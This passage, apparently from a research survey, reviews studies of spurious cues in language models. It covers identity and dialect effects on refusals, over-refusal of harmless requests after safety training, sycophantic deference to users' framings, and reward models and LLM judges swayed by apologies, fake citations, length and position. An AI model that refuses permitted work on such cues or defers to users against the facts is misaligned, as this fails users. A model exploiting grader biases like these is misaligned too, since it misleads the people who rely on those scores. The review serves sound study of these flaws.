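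In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) come closest to testing race by changing one word. They asked Gemma 3 12B to respond in one sentence to the opening words of a Wikipedia sentence, after the user had said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" or the same with "White". Compared with "White", "Black" raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points and "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8 points. The other model they tested, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused.

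But "refusal" here means any failure to complete the sentence. Of 1,743 refusals, only 38 were explicit refusals on policy grounds, and the White user got 15 of those, more than any other user. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence. It is still unfair if a model makes Black users ask twice, but these results are weak evidence that the word "Black" triggers a safety rule.

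Haq and Saldías also wrote the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English, without a biography. The number of evasions fell from 630 for the self-described Black user to 116 for African American English. This fall seems to come mainly from leaving out the biography, because a control instruction in standard English without one led to only 95 evasions. The control therefore doesn't support their conclusion that dialect bypasses the model's safeguards. Singaporean English led to 16 evasions, fewer than the control.

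The affiliation of a program's intended users can affect whether a model agrees to write it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes giving the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 coding requests with added phrases about who would use the code. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks by the study's own standard. According to Lawfare, the model refused 45% of the time when the code was for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned the group's sensitivity and the possibility that helping would break a policy. Lawfare suspects that the report may have selected its most striking results.

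A person's appearance in a picture can also affect whether a model refuses. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six models that accept images the same questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the questions about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of those about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. Each group had only ten pictures, all computer-generated, so differences in setting or pose could have contributed, but the gaps persisted when the researchers repeated the test with real photographs.

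Identity isn't always irrelevant, though. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared refusals when a joke's speaker was identified with refusals when only its target was. For blind speakers, refusals fell by about 16 points. For a straight speaker joking about a bisexual person, Claude's refusals rose by 20. The paper objects to both changes because they judge the speaker instead of the request. But people often find a joke about a minority more hurtful from an outsider, so someone who judges requests by their likely harm could reasonably count the speaker's identity as relevant. (Refusals also vary with the group that a request targets, as *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found, but the target is part of the request itself.)

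### What safety training leaves behind

These experiments don't explain where the cues come from. Xue and colleagues point to one source, the harmless parts of harmful training requests, which they call refusal triggers.

GPT-4o extracted the triggers from the harmful requests. For each request, it was told to list the harmless events, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. Each rewrite was checked by submitting it to GPT-4o as an ordinary request. If GPT-4o didn't agree to help, the extraction was repeated.

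One training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents. The cleaned version asks how to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". Xue and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase it at three levels:

- Level 1 uses different words but keeps every object and action.
- Level 2 may drop one element. Here it drops "legally".
- Level 3 may drop as much as it likes. Here it loses the filing cabinet and becomes "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment".

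After safety training that included ordinary harmless requests, their Llama 3 model refused 71.37% of the cleaned requests, up from 3.63%. It refused 70.56% at Level 1, 64.26% at Level 2 and 45.38% at Level 3. Changing the words while keeping the content made almost no difference. The model seems to have associated refusal more with the things and actions mentioned in the harmful requests than with exact phrases. Sentence structure may also matter, since Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models can learn to associate particular grammatical patterns with particular topics.

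This experiment doesn't isolate any single cue, such as "Can you help me", because a cleaned request keeps many features of the original. The cleaning can also add features, such as the word "legally".

The remedy that Xue and colleagues propose replaces the general harmless examples with the cleaned requests, paired with helpful answers. These are the full results for the Llama 3 model, with 248 such examples and with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers:

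| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refused, harmless requests* | | | |
| General conversation (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hardest part | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Not refused, harmful requests* | | | |
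| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples led to far fewer refusals than Alpaca on every harmless test. Refusals still remained above the starting level on all five tests, and the model refused more than half of the hardest OR-Bench prompts. The paper's text says that the matched examples brought refusals below the starting level, which contradicts its own figures.

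The remedy also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the share it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% with Alpaca to 8.0% with the remedy. When the researchers trained the same model by reinforcement learning, this share rose more, from 8.2% to 25.3%, while refusals of the hardest OR-Bench prompts fell from 98.5% to 57.1%. All these figures come from keyword labels, so they are as uncertain as those labels.

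The matched examples apparently worked because they were close to the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with Level 2 rephrasings, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%. With Level 3 rephrasings, refusals reached 60%, slightly worse than with Alpaca.

Refusal triggers may explain only some of these refusals. After training with Alpaca, the model refused nearly all the school mathematics problems, which share very little with requests for help with crime. It may have learned to answer only requests that looked like Alpaca's and to refuse most others. Alpaca's instructions differ from harmful requests in topic, style and wording, so a model can tell the two sets apart by those features alone. A cleaned request and its original differ mainly in harm, so the model has to learn something about harm to answer one and refuse the other. On this view, the matched examples help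 because they rule out many shortcuts, including ones that nobody has identified.

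## Which ways of phrasing a claim make models defer to the user?

The refusal studies mostly varied who was asking, while research on sycophancy more often varies how the user phrases a claim. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions with short answers that a program can check. Each model answered every question first with no user opinion, then with the user supporting the correct answer, and then with the user supporting a plausible wrong one. The researchers used 21 types of wording for the user's opinion, grouped into eight dimensions such as confidence and expertise.

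### Why one flip rate misleads

Many studies report a single flip rate, the share of answers that change after the user gives an opinion. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right on its own. The researchers ask all 100 again with the user supporting the correct answer, and once more with the user supporting a wrong one:

| Answer on its own | User supports | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Rate |
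|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | a wrong answer | 48 | 12 | Sycophancy rate: 12/60 = 20% |
| 60 right | the correct answer | 57 | 3 | Regression rate: 3/60 = 5% |
| 40 wrong | the correct answer | 20 | 20 | Correction rate: 20/40 = 50% |
| 40 wrong | a wrong answer | 4 | 36 | Self-correction rate: 4/40 = 10% |

The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong when the user supports a wrong answer. The regression rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong even though the user supports the correct answer. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become correct when the user supports the correct answer.

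In this example, 39 of the 200 repeated answers switched between right and wrong, a flip rate of about 20%, but 24 of those switches were from wrong to right. A model whose answers never changed in response to users would have a flip rate of zero, but users could never correct it.

Seo and colleagues report average rates across topics of 19.5% for sycophancy, 4.5% for regression, 52.8% for correction and 9.6% for self-correction, which are close to the invented figures. Larger models had lower sycophancy rates but were no better at correcting themselves. One weakness of the sycophancy rate is that it counts any wrong answer, including one the user never suggested.

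Even this rate mixes up two things. A low rate can mean that the user's claim had little effect, or that the model strongly favoured its own answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two using the probabilities that a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question:

lead = ln( probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer )

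push = lead before the claim − lead after the claim

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested answer 0.10, a lead of ln 8 = 2.1. A second model gives them 0.98 and 0.005, a lead of ln 196 = 5.3. A claim with a push of 3 lowers both leads by 3, which changes the first model's answer but not the second's.

The size of the lead matters when comparing models. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. The training that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so the assistants changed their answers less often, even where the claims pushed them just as hard. Differences in lead may also explain why the sycophancy rate in Seo and colleagues' data was 44% on the hardest questions and 12% on the easiest.

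### "We think" and the other framings

Seo and colleagues measure a dimension's influence by the gap in accuracy between its most and least persuasive types:

| Dimension | What the user's wording varies | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Unity | "I think" or "we think" | Largest for wrong opinions |
| External source | A friend, an expert, an article or ChatGPT said so | Large |
| Confidence | "Very sure" or "not very sure" | Large |
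| Expertise | The user is or isn't an expert | At most 0.02 |
| Hierarchy | The user will evaluate the answer, or always trusts AI | At most 0.02 |
| Social pressure | "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", or accuracy is optional | At most 0.02 |
| Stake | An important project or mere curiosity | At most 0.04 |
| Consequence | The user has already submitted an answer or is still exploring | At most 0.04 |

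The strongest framing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28. The next strongest framing, in which an unnamed expert supported X, lowered accuracy by 0.16.

But the "we" framing also changes the question, from what *you* think in all the other framings to what *we* think. Someone who has just heard "we think the answer is X" could reasonably reply "X" without believing it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario.

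Their results suggest that this accounts for much of the effect. They also tested "We think the answer is X. What do *you* think the answer is?" This lowered accuracy by at most 0.16, since a larger drop would have made it the second strongest framing. Changing "you" to "we" in the question therefore accounts for at least 0.13 of the full "we" framing's 0.29 drop. With the full "we" framing, accuracy was only 0.57 even on the easiest questions, where most other framings had little effect, as one would expect if models were reporting the group's stated view.

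The effects of confidence and source don't have this problem. "Not very sure" was the least persuasive wording whether the user was right or wrong, and ChatGPT was less persuasive as a source than the human experts.

Seo and colleagues also lack a control that Yao and colleagues included, a sentence that names an option without supporting it: "One of the listed options is B." This sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. Part of the fall in accuracy after any opinion may therefore occur simply because the wrong answer appears in the prompt. This is less of a problem when comparing Seo and colleagues' framings with each other, because they all name the answer.

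### The dispute over authority

Earlier studies found that authority strongly affects models' answers. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those studies often used questions that look factual but are open to dispute, such as who the father of physics is.

This explanation doesn't fit one of the studies they cite. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) used questions from US medical licensing exams, which have a single marked answer, and added a hint that someone at one of four stages of medical training thought a particular wrong option was correct. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% without a hint to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The effect shrank at each stage down to a first-year student, although the wrong option stayed the same.

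A user's claimed expertise can also have little effect on whether models defer on exam questions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before supporting a wrong answer. Their stated level changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any of seven models.

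A better explanation is that models defer more to a third party's authority than to the user's own. In the medical study the physician was a third party, while in the MMLU study the users vouched for themselves. Seo and colleagues' own results show the same split. "An expert in this area said the answer is X" was their second strongest framing, while "I am an expert in this area" made almost no difference. This comparison is especially useful because both framings were tested on the same questions and models.

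Newer models show the same pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that four frontier models deferred more to credible sources than to users. They also tested prompts in which the user and another source supported different wrong answers. When the source seemed more trustworthy than the user, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. A neutral third party had less influence than the user, so the source's advantage comes from its credibility and not just from being a third party.

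It is unclear why a user's own credentials have so little effect. The MMLU study found that a model's internal representations of beginners and experts largely overlap, but this explains little. The result may also not hold for every kind of authority. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) assigned levels of authority to both the model and the advocate of an answer. Models assigned lower levels were generally easier to sway, though the highest-ranking advocates swayed models of every level about equally.

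Seo and colleagues' wordings hardly test pressure to agree. "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", for example, presses the model to be accurate. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, "I insist the answer is X" swayed models more than a plain statement from a professor who specialised in the topic, so pressure to agree can matter on factual questions too.

### Reassurance, certainty and a casual friend

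Requests for reassurance also pressure a model to agree. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) presented the same personal situation in eight versions. One was neutral, six added that the user was certain, unsure, upset, in need of reassurance, supported by other people or doubted by them, and one told the model to judge independently. Nine open models gave advice, judged Reddit posts whose writers the site's users had found to be in the wrong, or said whether they agreed with statements that rested on unsupported assumptions.

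The study's sensitivity score compares every pair of the eight responses and counts the share in which one is sycophantic and the other isn't. If m responses are sycophantic, the score is

m(8 − m) / 28

This score is 12/28 = 0.43 whether two or six of the eight responses are sycophantic. It measures how often the verdict changes but not in which direction, so the separate effects of each cue are more informative. In a check on part of the data, asking for reassurance raised agreement with the unsupported statements by 22 percentage points and approval of the Reddit posters by 15. Two paraphrases of the request had nearly the same average effects. Saying that one was upset raised approval by 5 points but barely changed agreement, and the sign of that small effect changed with the paraphrase.

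These tasks have no certain answers, since Reddit users can be mistaken. A GPT-4 judge that labelled the open-ended advice matched human labels 86% of the time. None of the eight versions is an irrelevant rewording that could serve as a control, so some of the sensitivity may be variation that any rewording would cause.

For questions without a correct answer, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compare opposite nudges. They add "It's certainly A" to a question, then "It's certainly not A", and calculate

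S = log₁₀( (P₁ + τ) / (P₀ + τ) )

P₁ is the share of questions on which the model chooses A after the nudge towards A, and P₀ is the share after the nudge away from A. A constant τ of one millionth prevents division by zero. If a model chooses A 60% of the time after the first nudge and 30% after the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, were tested on moral judgments, comparisons of two responses and debate questions. Sycophancy scores generally rose as the user's wording went from "maybe" to "probably" to "certainly", most consistently in commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A." On debate questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from the user's view when the user was certain. Telling models not to be sycophantic did not work reliably, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Having models work out what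 they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced most scores to near zero.

The formula exaggerates extreme cases. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, which is possible only if the model never chose A after being nudged away from it. With 500 questions, one such choice would have lowered the score to about 2.7. The method also lacks a neutral version, so it can't show which of the two nudges had the effect.

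Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, also tests opposite claims. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually disagreed that films are better than books, so it seems to have had a stable preference rather than being sycophantic. On seven of 25 topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time.

Agreement on those seven topics averaged 93% when the prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation, 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt cast the model as an expert. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The casual prompt asked for a "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis" and introduced the claim with "I think". The neutral prompt had neither phrase, and the expert prompt attributed the claim to "a user". Buchan had also picked the topics because the model agreed with both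 sides under the casual prompt, so agreement was likely to fall with other prompts. With the neutral prompt, the model still accepted true statements, such as that the Earth is round. These results cover only one small model and seven topics.

### Which of these cues are irrelevant?

Bhalla and Gligorić argue that a user's certainty adds no evidence, so a model that responds to it is being sycophantic. This seems too strong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its own a probability of 70% and the user's 30%. If users who say they are very sure are right 80% of the time, the odds in favour of the user's answer become

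(30/70) × (80/20) = 1.7

and the model should switch. If users who are less sure are right 60% of the time, the odds are (30/70) × (60/40) = 0.64, and it should not. Confidence is evidence to the extent that confident people are right more often, and the same goes for experts and articles.

Seo and colleagues supplied both a correct and a wrong opinion for every question, so confident users and experts were wrong exactly as often as they were right. The models received one prompt at a time, so they could not detect this. The results therefore show that models rely on confidence and expertise, but not that they are wrong to do so.

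Other cues are clearly irrelevant to a factual answer. A user's need for reassurance doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, and neither does mentioning an option in the prompt. Distress may be a good reason to change the tone of a reply, as Huang and colleagues point out, but it isn't a reason to change the factual answer. Even if a user's insistence is some evidence for a claim, it is weaker evidence than a specialist's opinion, so a model shouldn't give it more weight.

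Trying to remove all of a model's deference to users can also remove deference that is useful. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models, choosing weights that supported deference to users. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources.

Some of the user opinions that Seo and colleagues treat as wrong aren't wrong. When the user supported a wrong answer to "What sort of creature is the water moccasin?", 84% of responses changed from right to wrong. But the supposedly wrong answer to questions like this sometimes named a broader or narrower category, and a water moccasin is a snake, a reptile and a viper. Seo and colleagues attribute earlier findings to disputed answers, but some of their own questions have the same problem.

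### What a fixed grid leaves out

Seo and colleagues list one wording for each of their 21 types, and another wording of the same idea could give a different result. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested seven open models on questions in six African languages, using three pairs of English phrases. In each pair, one phrase presented a wrong option as a possible answer and the other presented it as the correct one. Calling it correct raised the rate at which models chose it by 42.5 points with one pair, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with the third. In a separate test in Twi, paraphrasing the user's claim reduced Qwen3 8B's rate from 70.8% to 4.2%. Because wording can matter this much, a gap of 0.02 between two of Seo and colleagues' types is weak evidence that the ideas behind them differ in effect.

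A grid that changes one thing at a time also misses combinations. Awuni and colleagues found that asking a model to check the question independently lowered its use of the wrong option by 17 points on average. But the request helped much less when the user called the option correct, so the extra effect of calling it correct was 40.2 points with the request, compared with 20.5 without it. Seo and colleagues tested their 21 types separately. Choosing one type from each of their eight dimensions gives 1,440 combinations, though not all would make sense.

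Deference also depends on cues that no dimension covers, such as where and when a claim appears. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it, without changing the text, increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Timing had a larger effect in Yao and colleagues' experiments. "I think the answer is X" changed between 12% and 52% of the assistants' correct answers when it came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when the user sent it as a reply after the model had answered. Seo and colleagues' grid could not have revealed this effect of timing, because all their conversations ended with the model's first answer.

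## Which surface features raise a score from a reward model or an LLM judge?

The cues behind refusals and sycophancy are mostly in the user's message, but those that affect a grading model's scores are usually in the response being graded, such as its length, layout or tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five of these cues: length, structure (chiefly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones). For each cue, they used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make a pair of responses to each of 100 questions, one with more of the cue than the other. Three people then compared the responses in each pair and could call a tie.

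### Skew and miscalibration

Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the response with more of the cue. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice conflicts with the human majority. Suppose a model prefers the response with more jargon in 70 of 100 pairs, a skew of 70%, while people prefer it in 40, a skew of 40%. Miscalibration is 30% if the model's 70 pairs include all 40 of those pairs, but 90% if they include only 10. Miscalibration can be high even when a model and people have the same skew, because they may favour the cue in different pairs.

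Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Overall, the models preferred the response with more of the cue in over 60% of pairs and conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%, compared with 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in more than half of pairs.

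The reward models' largest skew was toward lists, which they preferred 89.5% of the time. But people liked the lists about as much, and miscalibration for this cue was only about 15%. A reward model's preference for lists is therefore a defect only if the standard is something other than human taste. The LLM judges differed from people most clearly on sycophancy. They preferred the more sycophantic response in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

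The 39.4% figure probably overstates the problem. People often disagree about which response is better, and a majority of three votes is somewhat noisy. The formula also counts a tie as a vote against the cue, so it marks a model wrong for picking the longer of two responses when people saw no difference.

### What the preference data contain

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response contained a list, it was the preferred response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a slight imbalance even though the reward models strongly favored jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five cues had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. These results fit the idea that training exaggerates small imbalances, but the researchers did not test it by training a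 model on balanced data.

They took training pairs in which neither response had a given cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The new pairs always put the cue in the worse response, so they train a model to penalise the cue even when its preference for that cue was no stronger than people's.

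Other cues come from the way researchers collected the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of the same preferences. Each pair of responses was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from that of the other five. For each pair they calculated

memorisation = average probability of the right choice when trained on the pair − average probability when not

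If the copies that had seen a pair gave the right choice a probability of 0.9 and the others gave it 0.4, memorisation is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A high value suggests that the model's general rules favour the wrong response, so it can only get the pair right by learning it individually.

Pairs in which people had preferred a very short answer or a refusal tended to have high values. Reward models apparently learn "longer is better" and "compliance is better" as general rules and memorise the exceptions. This could matter for safety, because such a model would tend to score an appropriate refusal too low when the request is unlike those in its training data.

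One of the two datasets, PRISM, contains responses from 21 chatbots, and which chatbot had written a response was among the strongest predictors of how well the reward models performed. In the other dataset, the models poorly predicted the preferences of people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the rest in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that all these results are associations, since they edited no responses. A reward model that favours a particular chatbot's style may partly be favouring good answers.

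Reward models get some of their biases from the pretrained models they are built on, not only from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares ten reward models and finds that those built on Llama favour "agency" (roughly, competence and self-assertion), while those built on Gemma favour "communion" (warmth and connection).

### Biases in strong reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected for it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models near the top of a public ranking and an older one based on DeBERTa. The models compared a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, about 184 words long, with a correct one that was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct solution was unpadded but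 usually preferred it when it was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was padded.

All five models penalised hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one, though the hedged version is more honest. The order of the options in a question also affected scores, with deviations of 2 to 28% across positions.

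For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right by itself, then had the user suggest an answer:

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

The AllenAI model seems simply to defer to suggestions, since it accepted almost all of the correct ones and most of the wrong ones. DeBERTa's results are harder to interpret because it rejected 40% of the suggestions that matched its own earlier choice, so some of its apparent sycophancy may just be instability when the prompt changes.

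Fein and colleagues also found that scores vary with which language model a response sounds like. They measured how much more probable a response was according to one language model than according to a panel of others, and correlated this with the score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. This is weaker evidence than the length experiment because they did not edit the responses' style, and text that is typical of a good language model may be better text.

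### Judges of safety

The apology test described at the start came from a wider study of LLM judges of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant collected 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. They tested five features:

- an apology and a statement of refusal at the start
- a fake citation, such as "According to Wikipedia and academic research"
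- a closing offer of help ("Is there anything else I can help you with?")
- extra length, added by having Command R reword the response without changing its meaning
- position, meaning which response the judge reads first

The tie test compares a response with a copy that has the feature added. The win-rate test adds the feature to all of one model's responses and measures by how many percentage points that model's win rate against another model changes.

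Each cell below gives the tie test result first and the win-rate test result second. A positive number means the judge favoured the feature or, for position, the first response.

| Judge | Apology | Position | Citation | Length | Offer of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 / 6 | 9 / 18 | −19 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 / 12 | 64 / 4 | 2 / −1 | 1 / 0 | −1 / −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 / 1 | 0 / 13 | −2 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
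| Command R | −49 / −8 | −36 / 0 | −48 / −8 | 8 / −1 | −4 / 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 / 1 | 0 / −12 | −3 / −5 | −5 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 / 5 | 1 / −1 | −9 / −5 | −22 / −2 | 2 / 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 / 4 | −1 / −16 | −4 / 0 | −5 / 0 | −17 / −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 / 10 | −11 / −29 | −16 / −5 | −12 / −1 | 10 / 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 / 15 | 5 / −4 | −10 / −3 | −25 / −1 | −14 / 0 |
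| GPT-4o | 83 / 13 | 0 / −15 | −4 / −7 | −14 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 / 12 | 1 / −23 | −7 / −5 | −9 / −1 | 2 / 0 |

Apologies had the largest effects in the tie test, but position mattered more in the win-rate test. GPT-4o mini had almost no preference for either position when the two responses were identical, probably because identical texts are easy to recognise as a tie. When the responses differed, position shifted its verdicts by 23 points. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for position, though it doubles the number of judgements. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this when testing the other features.

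Length had almost no effect on win rates. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found more length bias because the longer responses in those studies also contained more information.

Most judges marked responses down for the fake citation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count this as an error because they hold that the citation doesn't affect safety. That is doubtful for misinformation, since a made-up source makes a conspiracy theory more convincing and a judge could reasonably call that version less safe.

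The judges agreed with human annotators on 62 to 71% of pairs, and those that agreed more were not reliably more robust. This is unsurprising, because a judge that only checks for apologies can still agree with people much of the time.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, which decide by majority vote. One jury had the larger model from each company, another had the smaller ones, and a third had Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen for their strengths and for biases that might cancel out. The third jury was the most robust, but apologies and position still affected it. Apologies may still have had an effect because Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favour them, as the table shows, and can outvote Command R Plus. The results may also overstate this jury's robustness, because the researchers chose its members using the same tests.

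### Do newer judges do better?

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests eleven LLM judges for twelve biases and seven reward models for nine of them. All twelve biases were already known, so the benchmark can't reveal new cues like the triple spaces and invented details that Wang and colleagues found by automated search, or those that a program such as BiasScope proposes. For cues in the wording, a language model adds the cue to the worse response and removes it from the better one. The main measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that then become wrong.

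That share was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.3% for o4-mini and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models trained specifically as judges did worse, with shares as high as 42.4% for Prometheus 7B. Two recent Skywork reward models were at 11.4%. Attractive formatting misled even the better models, overturning 22% of Claude's correct verdicts and 20 to 22% of the Skywork models'.

These figures include changes that any rewriting would cause. Over the whole benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is clear evidence of bias. For one of the Skywork models they were 288 and 243, and Zhou and colleagues' version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.056. (Pooling the cues can hide a model that favours some of them and penalises others.)

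The results for gender and race are weaker than they look. Zhou and colleagues added a phrase such as "I am black" to the start of the better response, which reversed 55% of one reward model's correct verdicts. But such a phrase is out of place in a chatbot's answer about a topic like decimals. Without a control such as "I am tall", we can't tell whether the model lowered the score because of the mention of race or because the remark was irrelevant.

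Current models still have some of these biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven cues. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the judge criticised its first verdict for signs of the bias and decided again. For order, it instead gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge made the same choice when the order was swapped.

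| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 78.8 → 84.4 | 71.2 → 82.4 | 51.0 → 65.6 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 → 99.4 | 92.4 → 96.2 | 92.8 → 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 → 98.4 | 95.2 → 97.2 | 91.2 → 95.6 |
| Length | 94.0 → 98.6 | 95.0 → 95.8 | 76.4 → 91.6 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 → 89.8 | 86.2 → 89.4 | 78.9 → 82.5 |
| Claimed majority view | 95.4 → 97.4 | 88.4 → 92.8 | 90.2 → 96.2 |
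| Order | 87.4 → 91.8 | 80.0 → 78.2 | 83.7 → 87.8 |

Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same questions without the cues, so the models may have made some of the errors because they didn't know the answers. That can't explain much of the citation result, though, because the questions used to test citations and those used to test confident wording all came from TruthfulQA, and Opus 4.6 got 99% of the confident-wording questions right.

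Fake citations made these judges more likely to favor a response, whereas they made most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges less likely to. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Yin and colleagues asked which answer was correct, and they tailored the citations and scholarly language to each wrong answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked which response was safer, and they used the same stock source for every response. The direction of a bias in one grading task may not carry over to another.

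Warning the judge about citations beforehand worked better than self-criticism, raising Opus 4.6 to 90.6% and Gemma 4 to 74.8%. When Opus 4.6 reviewed its own verdicts, it often recognised that a citation was fabricated but still declared the verdict unbiased. The test can't show whether warned judges become too suspicious of genuine citations, because the answer with the citation was always wrong.

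Earlier studies cited by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that LLM judges also tend to favour their own responses. The judges might recognise their own style, or they might miss the same flaws when grading as when writing. Merely labelling text as the model's own seems to have little effect, at least for verdicts. When Yin and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that the verdict under review came from another model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

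### Editing the score

Some repairs leave most of the reward model alone. A reward model represents a response as a long list of numbers, h, and a final layer turns this list into a score:

r = w · h + b

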